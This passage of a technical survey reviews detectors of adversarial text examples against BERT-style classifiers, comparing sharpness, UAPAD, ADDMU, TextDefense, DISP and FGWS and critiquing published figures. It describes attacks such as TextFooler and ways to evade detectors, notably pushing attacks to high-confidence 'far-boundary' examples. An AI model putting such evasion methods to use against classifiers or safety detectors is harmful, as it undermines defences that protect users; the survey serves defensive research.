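Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples through Sharpness of Loss Landscape*, measure how steeply the target model's loss rises around a text. The loss for a label $y$ is $\ell(x, y) = -\log F_y(x)$, which is 0.01 at a confidence of 0.99 and 0.58 at a confidence of 0.56. Like the detectors in earlier sections, this one uses the label $\hat{y}$ that the model predicts for the text. If $x_0$ stands for the text's word vectors, the sharpness is the largest rise in loss within a small distance $\epsilon$:

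$$S(x_0) = \max_{\lVert x - x_0 \rVert \le \epsilon} \ell(x, \hat{y}) - \ell(x_0, \hat{y}).$$

The detector flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. The paper describes the score as this increase in loss, but its formula doesn't subtract the original loss, so a text that the model is unsure about gets a higher score even if the loss around it is flat.

Suppose the word vectors could move only along a line, by a distance $u$ of at most 0.5. The loss might be $0.1u^2$ around a clean text, a flat minimum, and $10u^2$ around an altered text, a steep one. The loss then rises by at most 0.025 for the clean text and 2.5 for the altered one. The model's confidence, which started at 1 in both cases, falls to 0.975 for the clean text and 0.08 for the altered one, so the predicted label changes only for the altered text.

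A real text is represented by hundreds of numbers per word, so the detector searches for the worst change with projected gradient descent. It computes the gradient of the loss, moves every number a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls the result back if the total change exceeds $\epsilon$. Zheng and colleagues used between one and ten steps.

They found that a fixed step size left some texts much closer to their maximum than others, which made the scores hard to compare. They therefore track a quantity called the Frank-Wolfe gap,

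$$g(x) = \max_{\lVert x' - x_0 \rVert \le \epsilon} \langle x' - x, \nabla \ell(x, \hat{y}) \rangle,$$

which estimates how much further the loss could rise if it kept rising at its current rate. The step size shrinks as the gap closes, and the search stops when the gap reaches a preset value $g_{\min}$:

$$\eta_k = \max\left\{0, \; \eta_0 \, \frac{g(x_k) - g_{\min}}{g(x_0) - g_{\min}}\right\}.$$

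(The paper prints "min" instead of "max", which would make every step zero.)

This adjustment accounts for much of the detector's performance. On texts altered by BERT-ATTACK, removing the adjustment lowers the AUC from 0.954 to 0.811 on short film reviews, from 0.957 to 0.896 on long ones, and from 0.987 to 0.924 on news articles. All three lower AUCs are below those for robust density estimation (RDE) in the same paper.

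The stopping rule may help for a reason other than the one Zheng and colleagues give. At the start of the search, the gap is proportional to the size of the gradient, which is tiny for a text the model classifies with high confidence. The search may therefore stop at once for many clean texts and continue for altered ones, which would widen the difference between their scores. Counting the steps for each kind of text would show whether this happens.

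### Results for sharpness detection

Zheng and colleagues tested the detector on SST-2, IMDb and AG News with BERT and RoBERTa as target models. They compared it with the Mahalanobis distance, DISP, FGWS, RDE and MDRE, and reported an average gain of 6.6 points in F1. The table gives AUCs for BERT, along with the RDE figures that Yoo and colleagues published for their own benchmark.

| Texts | Attack | Sharpness | RDE, run by Zheng and colleagues | RDE, run by Yoo and colleagues |
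|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long film reviews | PWWS | 0.945 | 0.901 | 0.952 |
| Long film reviews | TextFooler | 0.960 | 0.928 | 0.977 |
| Long film reviews | Stricter TextFooler | 0.907 | 0.863 | 0.987 |
| News articles | PWWS | 0.984 | 0.933 | 0.954 |
| News articles | TextFooler | 0.988 | 0.945 | 0.969 |
| News articles | Stricter TextFooler | 0.728 | 0.670 | 0.975 |
| Short film reviews | PWWS | 0.917 | 0.801 | 0.866 |
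| Short film reviews | TextFooler | 0.928 | 0.801 | 0.877 |
| Short film reviews | Stricter TextFooler | 0.751 | 0.771 | not tested |

RDE did worse in this comparison than in the original RDE paper. Sharpness still does better than RDE's original results on news articles and short reviews for the two ordinary attacks, but it does worse on long reviews. The two papers used different target models and texts, so small gaps between their results mean little.

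The steep drop on the stricter TextFooler may come partly from failed attacks in the test set. Zheng and colleagues state that they used only successful attacks unless noted otherwise, but their AUC for RDE on news articles, 0.670, matches the one Bao and colleagues report for a test that included failed attacks.

Sharpness flags fewer clean texts than RDE when the defender wants to catch nearly every attack. With thresholds set to catch 95% of texts altered by PWWS, TextFooler or BERT-ATTACK, sharpness flagged 4 to 5% of clean news articles, compared with 23 to 27% for RDE. It flagged 14 to 20% of clean long reviews (26 to 31% for RDE) and 16 to 32% of clean short ones (35 to 49% for RDE).

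Tuck and Verma later ran the sharpness detector as a baseline for GPS, which measures how masking words shifts a text's embedding. With RoBERTa as the target model, their results differ from the original results by up to ten points.

| Texts | Attack | Accuracy, Zheng and colleagues | Accuracy, Tuck and Verma |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | TextFooler | 90.7% | 87.4% |
| News articles | BERT-ATTACK | 94.1% | 83.7% |
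| Long film reviews | TextFooler | 80.1% | 88.8% |
| Long film reviews | BERT-ATTACK | 81.3% | 87.3% |

Tuck and Verma used a simplified version of BERT-ATTACK, which may explain some of the difference, but not the gap on TextFooler. They also tested sharpness on DeepWordBug's misspellings, which the original paper had left out, and its accuracy ranged from 77.5% to 89.5%. Sharpness was more accurate with RoBERTa than with DeBERTa in all nine combinations of dataset and attack.

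### A threshold that doesn't transfer

The sharpness detector uses only the target model, but Zheng and colleagues chose its threshold, step size and number of steps using adversarial examples made from held-out texts. Tuck and Verma tested what happens when the defender's tuning data doesn't match the texts or the model in use.

| Tuned on | Tested on | F1 without the change | F1 after the change |
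|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | IMDb reviews | 0.913 | 0.755 |
| IMDb reviews | Yelp reviews | 0.886 | 0.765 |
| RoBERTa | DeBERTa | 0.835 | 0.758 |
| DeBERTa | RoBERTa | 0.841 | 0.774 |

Changing the dataset removed more than half of the sharpness detector's advantage over flagging every text, which would give an F1 of 0.667. GPS lost at most 0.06 in the same four tests. Changing the attack changed the sharpness detector's F1 by at most 0.01 in each of six pairings. The detector is therefore attack-agnostic in practice, at least for these three attacks, even though its tuning uses adversarial examples.

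Tuck and Verma attribute the drops in performance to the fixed threshold. How much the loss rises depends on how confident a model is and how large its word vectors are, so a score that is high for one model may be ordinary for another. If altered texts still score higher than clean ones after the change, a defender may only need to set a new threshold using clean texts from the new source. An AUC for each changed setting would show whether altered texts still score higher, but the paper reports only F1.

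### One perturbation for every text

The sharpness detector has to search for the worst change separately for each text. A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that works on most inputs. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) defines it for images as a vector $v$ that meets two conditions:

$$\lVert v \rVert \le \xi \quad \text{and} \quad P\big(\hat{y}(x+v) \neq \hat{y}(x)\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

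where $\hat{y}(x)$ is the label the model predicts for $x$. The vector must be small, and adding it must change the model's label for at least a share $1-\delta$ of inputs.

Another survey, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), describes the original way of building a universal perturbation $v$. The program adds $v$ to an image, finds the small further change that pushes the image across the nearest decision boundary, and adds that change to $v$. It then shrinks $v$ if $v$ has grown too large, and repeats these steps with more images until $v$ fools the model often enough. The researchers who discovered universal perturbations argued that they exist because the decision boundary has a similar shape around many different inputs.

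Gao, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *On the Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Efficient Data-free Adversarial Detection*, use such a vector for defence. Their detector, UAPAD, rests on the idea that a push of moderate strength will carry an altered text back across the boundary but leave a clean text on its own side. It needs none of the target model's training data:

1. Take texts from an unrelated dataset. The experiments used MultiNLI, whose sentence pairs have nothing to do with film reviews or news.
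2. Convert the texts to word vectors and adjust these vectors until the target model assigns some label with more than 85% confidence. Discard any that don't reach this level.
3. Start with a random vector $v$ and repeatedly change it to raise the model's total loss when added to all the remaining inputs, keeping its length fixed.
4. Stop when $v$ pushes most of the predictions to one fixed label.

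To check a text, UAPAD runs the target model on $x$ and on $x + wv$, where $w$ sets the strength of the push, and flags the text if

$$\hat{y}(x + wv) \neq \hat{y}(x).$$

The fourth step raises a problem that the paper doesn't address. If $v$ pushes every text towards "negative", it can't change the label of a positive review that an attacker has already disguised as negative. With two labels in equal numbers, the detector would miss about half of the altered texts, and its accuracy couldn't exceed about 75%. UAPAD's accuracy is higher, so either $v$ doesn't push all texts the same way or the program uses a separate vector for each label.

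### Results for UAPAD

The table sets UAPAD's accuracy beside that of the sharpness detector, with BERT as the target model.

| Texts | Attack | Sharpness | UAPAD, successful attacks | UAPAD, failed attacks included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | PWWS | 85.4% | 82.5% | 78.8% |
| Short film reviews | TextFooler | 87.0% | 83.7% | 80.7% |
| Short film reviews | BERT-ATTACK | 90.2% | 87.4% | 84.9% |
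| Long film reviews | PWWS | 88.7% | 81.2% | 77.5% |
| Long film reviews | TextFooler | 90.9% | 84.1% | 78.3% |
| Long film reviews | BERT-ATTACK | 90.5% | 83.8% | 79.3% |
| News articles | PWWS | 94.9% | 94.4% | 86.3% |
| News articles | TextFooler | 96.3% | 95.8% | 88.6% |
| News articles | BERT-ATTACK | 96.3% | 94.9% | 92.0% |

Searching for the worst direction for each text beats using a single shared direction in all nine cases, though by less than two points on news articles. The comparison slightly favours sharpness, because its accuracy is reported at the best threshold, while UAPAD used a fixed $w$ of 0.5.

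Some of these figures are doubtful. On long film reviews altered by TextFooler, Gao and colleagues report an accuracy of 84.1% and an F1 of 72.6%, but on a test set that is half clean and half adversarial, as they describe theirs, that accuracy implies an F1 of at least 81%. In the test with failed attacks, almost all the figures for competing detectors match, digit for digit, those that Zheng and colleagues give for RoBERTa, although the UAPAD paper describes the target model as BERT. The two papers share several authors, and one of the descriptions must be wrong. The lower accuracies in the last column could therefore reflect a different target model instead of failed attacks.

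UAPAD's main advantage is that it needs only two queries per text, whatever the text's length. Because the model can process both queries in parallel, checking 1,500 short reviews took 3.58 seconds, compared with 3.42 seconds for classifying them without a detector. Running them in parallel would help less on a fully loaded server, since the detector still doubles the computation.

*RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) provides an independent test on texts altered by PWWS, with three target models per dataset. The last column comes from a separate run on unaltered texts only.

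| Texts | UAPAD accuracy | WDR accuracy | FGWS accuracy | Unaltered texts that UAPAD flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 91–94% | 92–94% | 89–92% | 10–15% |
| Long film reviews | 70–77% | 80–88% | 82–91% | 13–31% |
| Short reviews from Rotten Tomatoes | 79–81% | 56–77% | 82–84% | 17–31% |
| Short reviews from SST-2 | 69–83% | 64–81% | 63–82% | 16–43% |

UAPAD again does best on news and is the weakest of the three detectors on long reviews. Gao and colleagues suggest that attacks move long texts further from the originals. UAPAD's false alarms would be a serious burden for any service where most texts are clean. The worst case was ALBERT on SST-2, where UAPAD flagged 43% of unaltered reviews, even though ALBERT classified 93% of them correctly.

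These results also required a different strength $w$ for each model and dataset. The best values ranged from 0.2 to 0.3 for ALBERT and from 1.2 to 1.9 for RoBERTa, so the original setting of 0.5 would be too strong for ALBERT and too weak for RoBERTa. Rusert chose the values that gave the highest detection accuracy, which requires adversarial examples. Gao and colleagues' appendix also mentions adversarial examples among the data used to select settings, although they list UAPAD as needing no adversarial data.

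A defender could avoid this by treating $w$ as a threshold. With a larger $w$, the detector flags more clean and adversarial texts, so the defender could increase $w$ until the detector flags an acceptable share of clean texts. The smallest $w$ that changes a text's label could also serve as a score, which would give UAPAD an AUC and make it easier to compare with other detectors.

### Why altered texts might lie in steep regions

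Zheng and colleagues give two reasons for the steepness. First, training lowers the loss on clean texts, which moves them away from the decision boundary, but training never includes adversarial texts. Second, attack programs usually leave a text just across the boundary.

Both reasons concern the distance to the decision boundary. A short distance can by itself make the loss look steep, just as it enlarges TextDefense's word scores. If the same small push lowers the difference between two logits by 2, the loss rises by 0.06 in a clean text with a confidence of 0.99 and by 1.34 in an altered text with a confidence of 0.56. Zheng and colleagues offer plots of the loss around clean and altered texts as evidence, but these plots can't show whether the loss is steep because of this effect or because the model is unusually sensitive. Plots of the logits could show which explanation is right.

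Evidence from images suggests that only some adversarial examples lie in steep regions. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, distinguish two kinds. Some attacks exploit fragile patterns in the data that help the model predict labels but mean nothing to a human. Others, which the paper calls "adversarial bugs", exploit a blind spot of one particular trained network.

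To tell the two kinds apart, they trained four more copies of the target network from different random starting points. An altered image that also changes the copies' predictions exploits a pattern that all the networks learned, and one that hardly changes them is a bug. In example plots from CIFAR-10, the loss had a sharp minimum around a bug, while around the other kind it curved about as gently as around an ordinary image.

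Bugs were common only in weak attacks. When the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, 64% of the successful images left the copies' predictions nearly unchanged. The share fell to 40% at 3/255, 15% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255. A training method that favours flat minima reduced the share at 3/255 from 40% to 16%, which supports the link between bugs and sharpness.

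If text behaves the same way, a sharpness detector should work best on altered texts that fool only their target. Many of the film reviews altered by TextFooler may fit this description, since other classifiers usually labelled them correctly in Jin and colleagues' tests. Altered sentence pairs fooled other classifiers more often, but neither Zheng and colleagues nor Gao and colleagues tested their detectors on sentence pairs. The image attack also ran for 100 steps instead of stopping when the label first changed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

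*When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2026) challenges the explanation more directly. It proves that a flat loss protects a network against small changes to its input but not larger ones. In its experiments, adversarial examples often lay in large, flat regions where the model was confidently wrong. A detector that relies on nearby steepness would miss such examples.

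Another image paper, *GradID* (Razmjoo, Sharifian and Bagheri Shouraki, 2025), adds little to the steep-minimum explanation, though it appears to support it. Building on the sharpness findings, Razmjoo and colleagues propose that a steep loss forces the gradients with respect to the network's weights into fewer directions. They measure this by intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of points, estimated from distances between neighbours, much as in LID. Their detector computes the intrinsic dimension of the gradients for a reference set of clean images, adds the gradient for a new image, and flags the image if the estimate moves outside the normal range. It caught 93 to 100% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 85 to 95% on COCO, a set of everyday photographs.

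However, the method computes each gradient from the image's true label, which a deployed detector doesn't have. The loss for the true label is high whenever the model is wrong, so the gradient of a misclassified image will stand out whether or not the image lies in a steep region. Anyone who knew the true label could also find misclassified images without a detector. The normal range runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of clean images, so the rule flags about a fifth of them. Razmjoo and colleagues don't measure sharpness separately, so its connection to intrinsic dimension remains untested. Repeating the experiment with predicted labels would be the first step towards using the method on images or text.

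## Adversarial examples the model is confident about

Standard attacks leave most altered texts just across the decision boundary, so the detectors described so far may be detecting uncertain inputs rather than attacks. If so, an attacker could evade them by changing a few more words until the model is confident in the wrong label.

Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, tested this suspicion on robust density estimation (RDE), the hidden-state detector of Yoo and colleagues. For each altered text, they computed the gap between the model's confidence in its predicted label and its confidence in the runner-up. On average, the gap was small for texts that RDE caught and large for those it missed, both with TextFooler and with a misspelling attack by Pruthi and colleagues.

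Yin and colleagues also compared RDE with a detector that simply flags texts the target model classifies with low confidence. They used BERT as the target model, four attacks (TextFooler, BAE, TextBugger and the Pruthi attack) and four datasets (SST-2 film reviews, Yelp reviews, AG News articles and SNLI, where the task is to judge how two short sentences are related). On standard attacks, the low-confidence detector had a higher AUC than RDE in 11 of the 16 combinations of attack and dataset. They suggest that this is because a density fitted separately for each label roughly reproduces the model's own confidence.

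However, the large gaps among missed texts may have another cause. If an edit changed the meaning of a review, the model would be confident because its prediction was correct, and the text would look normal to any detector. Yin and colleagues later had people relabel altered texts, and the results suggest that edits often did change the meaning.

### Continuing the attack after the label flips

To remove the shortcut, Yin and colleagues added a condition to each attack. The altered text must flip the label, and the model's confidence in the wrong label $y'$ must also reach a minimum:

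$$F_{y'}(x_{adv}) \ge \epsilon.$$

They set $\epsilon$ to 0.9 for SST-2, Yelp and AG News and to 0.7 for SNLI, so that the model's average confidence would be about the same on altered and clean texts. They call these altered texts far-boundary examples.

In one example, an attack changed "rock" to "trembles" in a post about a football team, and the model chose the wrong label with 57% confidence. Changing "still" to "again" as well raised that confidence to 95%.

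A strong attack can easily meet the extra condition. TextFooler needed 4 to 19% more queries, and its success rate fell by at most about five points on any dataset. Success rates fell more for weaker attacks, with the Pruthi attack dropping from 74% to 51% on SNLI.

The next table gives averages over the 16 combinations of dataset and attack, with true positive rates at a false positive rate of 10%. Yin and colleagues built the distance baseline as a detector for comparison. For each label, it finds the 600 nearest training texts and averages their distances from the new text. Its score is the average distance for the predicted label minus the smallest average for any other label, so a text that still lies close to training texts with its original label scores high.

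| Detector | AUC, standard attacks | AUC, far-boundary | True positives, standard attacks | True positives, far-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.871 | 0.813 | 66% | 47% |
| Distance baseline | 0.856 | 0.809 | 64% | 45% |
| RDE | 0.870 | 0.829 | 64% | 45% |

### Are the detectors worse than random?

Yin and colleagues state that RDE and the distance baseline do worse than random guessing on far-boundary examples. They cite four tests in which RDE's F1 lies between 31% and 48%, which they compare with 50% for a random guess.

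That is the wrong benchmark. A detector that flags half of all texts at random does have an F1 of 50% on a balanced test set. But Yin and colleagues fixed the false positive rate at 10%, and a random detector with that rate also flags 10% of the adversarial texts. Its precision is 0.5 and its true positive rate 0.1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 + 0.1} \approx 0.17.$$

Every far-boundary result for RDE and the distance baseline with BERT is above this value. The lowest AUC is 0.725 for RDE and 0.629 for the distance baseline, both above 0.5.

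The low-confidence detector fell to chance in one case, on SNLI pairs altered by the Pruthi attack, where it caught 10.2% of far-boundary texts while flagging 10% of clean ones. RDE fell slightly below chance in a different test, with an F1 of 15.6% on an LSTM classifier, but that test used standard TextFooler, so confidence wasn't the cause.

Yin and colleagues also describe the problem as more severe than Yoo and colleagues had reported. The two papers found similar drops in RDE's AUC, an average of four points here compared with three to six in the earlier test. The larger drop is in the true positive rate at the low false positive rates that a working service needs. On Yelp reviews altered by TextFooler, RDE's AUC fell by seven points, from 0.896 to 0.827, while its true positive rate fell from 72% to 31.5%.

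The far-boundary set also leaves part of the shortcut in place. The low-confidence detector has an AUC of 0.813 on this set, but it would have about 0.5 if confidence no longer separated clean from altered texts. Confidence can separate them even when the averages match. Suppose the model has a confidence of 0.995 on nine out of ten clean texts and 0.55 on the tenth, an average of 0.95. If an attacker always stops at 0.95, the averages match, but every altered text has lower confidence than 90% of the clean ones. The far-boundary attack still stops at a fixed threshold, 0.9 instead of 0.5. A stricter test would match the full distribution of confidences.

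### Two kinds of uncertainty

Yin and colleagues proposed ADDMU (adversary detection with data and model uncertainty) to detect these harder cases. It relies on the idea that a model can give a confident answer that changes under small disturbances. ADDMU takes two measurements, disturbing the model in one and the text in the other.

Model uncertainty uses dropout, as the image detector of Feinman and colleagues did. ADDMU runs the target model $N_m = 10$ times on the same text, each time switching off a random 20% of its internal units. If $v_i$ is the variance of the confidence in label $i$ over these runs, the model uncertainty is the average of the variances over all labels in the set $\mathcal{Y}$:

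$$\mathrm{MU}(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\sum_{i \in \mathcal{Y}} v_i.$$

With two labels and four runs, confidences of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.98 have a variance of 0.000025. If the last confidence is 0.60 instead, the variance is 0.028, about a thousand times as much, because that run nearly changed the label.

Data uncertainty leaves the model alone and masks random parts of the text. ADDMU makes $N_d = 100$ copies, 25 at each of four masking rates from 10% to 40%, and measures how much confidence in the original prediction $y$ is missing on average:

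$$\mathrm{DU}(x) = \frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{i=1}^{N_d}\left(1 - F_y(x_i)\right).$$

If four copies have confidences of 0.97, 0.90, 0.40 and 0.65, their average is 0.73 and the data uncertainty is 0.27.

These two numbers have different scales, so ADDMU converts each to a p-value using a set of clean texts. The p-value $q_m$ is the share of clean texts whose model uncertainty is at least as large as the new text's, and $q_d$ is the same share for data uncertainty.

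Fisher's method, a standard way to combine separate tests, then merges the two. If the text is clean and the p-values are independent, the statistic

$$X = -2(\ln q_m + \ln q_d)$$

follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom. For two p-values with product $P$, the combined p-value works out as $P(1-\ln P)$.

For a text with $q_m = 0.04$ and $q_d = 0.03$, the product is 0.0012, $X$ is 13.45, and the combined p-value is $0.0012 \times 7.73 \approx 0.009$. Each measure alone would place the text among the most unstable 3 or 4% of clean texts, but together they place it in the top 1%. ADDMU uses the product as its score, which ranks texts in the same order as the combined p-value.

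The two measures are probably not independent, because both come from the same model processing the same text. An ordinary review with mixed opinions is likely to be unstable under both dropout and masking. In the extreme case where the two p-values are always equal, the second adds no evidence, and a defender who flagged texts with a combined p-value below 0.01 would wrongly flag 3.6% of clean texts instead of 1%. This doesn't distort the published results, since Yin and colleagues set the threshold by the false positive rate they observed. But the combined value can't be relied on as a real probability.

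Both measures also depend partly on confidence. If a disturbance lowers the difference between two logits by 2, a confidence of 0.999 falls to 0.993, while one of 0.95 falls to 0.72. A far-boundary text at 0.95 would therefore look less stable than a typical clean text even if the disturbance changed both texts' logits equally. Computing the variance from logits would show how much of ADDMU's advantage remains without this effect.

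### How well ADDMU works

ADDMU's average AUC was 0.907 on standard attacks and 0.889 on far-boundary examples, where it was six points ahead of RDE, the next-best method. The table gives averages over the four attacks with BERT as the target model, again at a false positive rate of 10%.

| Texts | Low confidence, far-boundary | RDE, far-boundary | ADDMU, far-boundary | ADDMU, standard attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
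| SST-2 film reviews | 27% | 25% | 55% | 61% |
| AG News articles | 73% | 67% | 89% | 98% |
| Yelp reviews | 64% | 49% | 73% | 75% |
| SNLI sentence pairs | 23% | 39% | 46% | 60% |

The paper's claim that ADDMU keeps more than 90% of its performance on far-boundary examples holds for AUC in every case, but not for the true positive rate, which fell from 73% to 51% on SST-2 reviews altered by TextBugger. Some far-boundary test sets were also small, with only 90 altered texts for the Pruthi attack on SST-2.

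Dropout alone detects far-boundary examples almost as well as dropout and masking combined. Model uncertainty, measured with dropout, had an average AUC of 0.883, and data uncertainty, measured with masking, had 0.860. Combining them raised the AUC by less than 0.01 over dropout alone. On SNLI, combining them could make detection worse. Dropout alone caught 61% of far-boundary texts from the Pruthi attack, masking alone 14%, and the two together 45%. Yin and colleagues suggest that this task needs a more careful way to vary the text. SNLI sentences average only eight words, so masking one or two can easily remove the information that the answer depends on.

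Random masking can also help other detectors. When Yin and colleagues averaged RDE's score over masked copies of each text, its true positive rate on far-boundary Yelp reviews altered by TextFooler rose from 31.5% to 61.5%. But with RoBERTa as the target model, the same averaging lowered RDE's AUC on news articles from 0.887 to 0.819.

With BERT, ADDMU needs about 110 runs of the target model for each review or news article, 10 with dropout and 100 on masked copies. According to an appendix, Yin and colleagues averaged the dropout measure over ten masked versions of the text, so the total would be 200 if each version needs its own ten runs. ADDMU uses only the model's outputs, but the defender has to be able to switch dropout on, which a customer who rents a classifier through an interface usually can't do.

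Yin and colleagues call their setting unsupervised because ADDMU doesn't train on adversarial examples. But they used 100 held-out texts that they had attacked to choose the numbers of runs, the dropout rate and the masking rates. So few settings leave little room to overfit to one attack. A defender with no adversarial examples would have to guess the settings or use theirs.

### TextDefense at higher confidence

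Shen and colleagues ran a similar test on TextDefense, which flags a text if deleting single words sharply changes the model's confidence, and pushed the attacks further. They kept TextBugger, TextFooler and PWWS running until the model's score for the true label fell below a target. With two labels, a target of 0.10 means at least 90% confidence in the wrong label, the same level Yin and colleagues used, and a target of 0.02 means at least 98%. The table shows averages across the three attacks. Its last column gives the share of altered texts that a program trained to judge grammar accepted.

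| Target for the true label's score | Attack success rate | Words changed | AUC of TextDefense | Acceptable texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 82% | 20% | 0.908 | 44% |
| 0.10 | 76% | 22% | 0.833 | 37% |
| 0.05 | 68% | 24% | 0.748 | 33% |
| 0.02 | 55% | 27% | 0.645 | 26% |

Shen and colleagues call the detector "almost unusable" at the last level. Much of the decline occurs because the confidence curve is flat at high confidence. A deletion that would score 0.24 near the decision boundary scores only about 0.03 at a confidence of 0.98, close to its score in a clean text.

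Attacks are harder when the model must be confident in the wrong answer. TextBugger's success rate fell from 67% at the first confidence target to 30% at the last, where it changed 41% of the words. TextFooler was affected much less. At the last target, it still succeeded on 76% of texts while changing 23% of the words, and TextDefense's AUC against it was 0.662.

At 90% confidence, TextDefense's AUC of 0.833 is lower than ADDMU's average of 0.90 on Yelp reviews. The comparison is rough because the attacks, target models and choice of clean texts differ. ADDMU's own test set the minimum confidence no higher than 90%, so it doesn't show whether the method would still work at 98%, where TextDefense nearly fails.

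### Do confident examples keep their meaning?

If an attacker can only make the model highly confident by ruining the text, it matters less that a detector misses such texts. Yin and colleagues hold that far-boundary examples are about as good as ordinary ones, but Shen and colleagues argue that most of the TextFooler and PWWS texts that the model is confident about have changed in meaning and so aren't adversarial examples.

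Yin and colleagues paid workers to rate from 1 to 5 how well the altered texts preserved the original meaning. Three workers rated each text, with 50 texts from each of three attacks. The average on SST-2 was 3.96 for standard attacks and 3.90 for far-boundary ones, and on Yelp it was 4.11 and 4.08. An automatic grammar checker found only slightly more errors in the far-boundary texts.

In Shen and colleagues' experiment, the share of acceptable texts fell by about half between the first and last targets for TextBugger and TextFooler, and by about a quarter for PWWS. But these texts reached up to 98% confidence, whereas the texts the workers rated were at about 90%. Between targets of 0.20 and 0.10, acceptability fell only from 44% to 37%. The measurements are therefore compatible, and a large loss of quality may begin only above 90% confidence. They also measure different things, since a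 badly misspelt insult fails a grammar test but is still an insult.

The relabelling experiment in the ADDMU paper shows that average ratings can hide serious damage. Yin and colleagues asked workers to label texts from standard attacks as positive or negative, then counted how often the answer was the opposite of the original label, separately for texts that ADDMU caught and texts that it missed. In one missed text, BAE had replaced "bright" with "bad" in a remark about new movies. The last column below is calculated from their figures and leaves out all texts with a changed label.

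| Texts | Label changed, caught texts | Label changed, missed texts | True positive rate, all texts | True positive rate, label unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, TextFooler | 13% | 36% | 67% | 74% |
| SST-2, BAE | 14% | 60% | 46% | 65% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 21% | 41% | 79% | 83% |
| Yelp, BAE | 23% | 43% | 73% | 78% |

Shen and colleagues blamed TextDefense's misses on changed labels without having this count. The count supports part of their argument, because changed labels were two to four times as common among missed texts as among caught ones. But ADDMU still misses about a third of the genuine BAE examples on SST-2 when texts with changed labels are excluded.

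The figures also imply that about 39% of all the BAE texts on SST-2, and 20% of the TextFooler texts, had changed their true label, even though the attacks stopped as soon as the model's prediction flipped. Yet the average rating for meaning on SST-2 was close to 4 out of 5, so a difference of 0.06 in that average is little help in estimating how many more labels change when an attack continues to 90% confidence.

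Another result in the same paper suggests that the additional edits made the wording more unusual, even though the workers' ratings hardly changed. One baseline flags texts to which the language model GPT-2 assigns low probability, without using the target model. On the three datasets other than SNLI, it detected far-boundary texts better than standard ones for every attack. On SST-2 reviews altered by TextFooler, its AUC rose from 0.724 to 0.806.

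The evidence from Shen and colleagues is weaker than their conclusion. They don't say how many texts changed meaning, and they print only four examples, in which "great" becomes "whopping" or "bully", and "perfectly" becomes "rather" or "dead". These edits remove much of the praise, but the model's confidence in the wrong label is only 81 to 87%, too low to meet even the 0.10 target. TextDefense still works well in that range, so the examples can't explain why it fails at 98% confidence. To settle the question, independent readers would have to relabel the texts with the highest model confidence, including both those TextDefense caught and those it missed.

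### Newer detectors and the same assumption

Recent work still assumes that adversarial texts lie near the decision boundary. Zhu and colleagues list this among the hypotheses behind RTD-Guard, and Tuck and Verma call it a "crucial theoretical foundation" of their detector GPS, which they tested only on standard attacks. Rusert's *RedHerring* attack creates the reverse problem by altering texts so that they set off the detector while the classifier still labels them correctly.

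GPS may cope better than TextDefense, because it measures how far the text's embedding moves when a word is masked, and that movement doesn't shrink when the model's confidence levels off near its maximum. Some confident examples may also remain fragile. In the film review that Mosca and Rando-Ramirez analysed, the model was 98% confident in the wrong label, yet removing either of two substituted words restored the right one. Tuck and Verma could test this by adding a minimum confidence to TextFooler, as Yin and colleagues did, and raising it in steps from 0.5 to 0.98.

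## Defences built or trained for particular attacks

TextDefense nearly fails when the target model is 98% confident in the wrong label. A restorer, which tries to undo the attacker's edits, can in principle handle such texts, because a successful repair restores the true label however confident the model was in the false one. But a restorer needs some information about what the edits look like, which limits it to the attacks its designers had in mind.

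### Finding altered words and restoring them

*Learning to Discriminate Perturbations for Blocking Adversarial Attacks in Text Classification* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) introduces DISP, which puts two BERT-based networks in front of the target model. The discriminator labels each word or piece of a word as altered or unaltered. The embedding estimator blanks out each flagged word and uses the two words on either side to predict a vector of 300 numbers for it. DISP then inserts the dictionary word with the closest vector and passes the repaired text to the target model.

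The discriminator learns from five kinds of random edit. Its F1 score for picking out the altered words depends heavily on the kind:

| Edit | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted letter | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| Deleted letter | 0.89 | 0.61 |
| Two swapped letters | 0.91 | 0.64 |
| Random word | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| One of the ten nearest words | 0.51 | 0.20 |

DISP detects misspellings much better than synonym substitutions, even though it trains on both, because a misspelling looks odd in any sentence and a synonym may fit well.

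DISP's repair can work without restoring the original word. It replaced "orignal" with "imaginative", which kept the review positive. It failed on "My reaction in a word: disapponitment", where the rest of the sentence gives no clue to the missing word. DISP filled in "that", and the target model wrongly labelled the review positive.

On short reviews, BERT's accuracy was 92.3% on clean text and averaged 63.5% under the five edits. DISP raised that average to 80.8%. When Zhou and colleagues replaced every flagged word with the true original, accuracy reached 84.3%. Imperfect guesses therefore account for 3.5 points of the remaining 11.5-point gap, and words that the discriminator missed account for the other 8. These edits were easier to handle than a real attack such as TextFooler, which searches systematically for the most damaging words. The researchers instead made 50 random variants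 of each review and kept one that flipped the label, if any did.

### Replacing rare words

FGWS relies on the tendency of synonym attacks to replace words with rarer ones. Mozes and colleagues, who proposed it in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, counted how often words appeared in the target model's training data. In long film reviews that PWWS had altered to fool RoBERTa, the natural logarithm of this count averaged 6.9 for the original words and 4.4 for their substitutes, so a typical substitute was about 12 times rarer than the word it replaced.

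The detector looks at every word whose log frequency is below a threshold $\delta$. It collects possible replacements from WordNet and from the nearest words in a vector space, and inserts the most frequent one if it is more common than the word in the text. If $x'$ is the result and $y$ is the label that the target model predicted for $x$, the detector flags the text when

$$F_y(x) - F_y(x') > \gamma.$$

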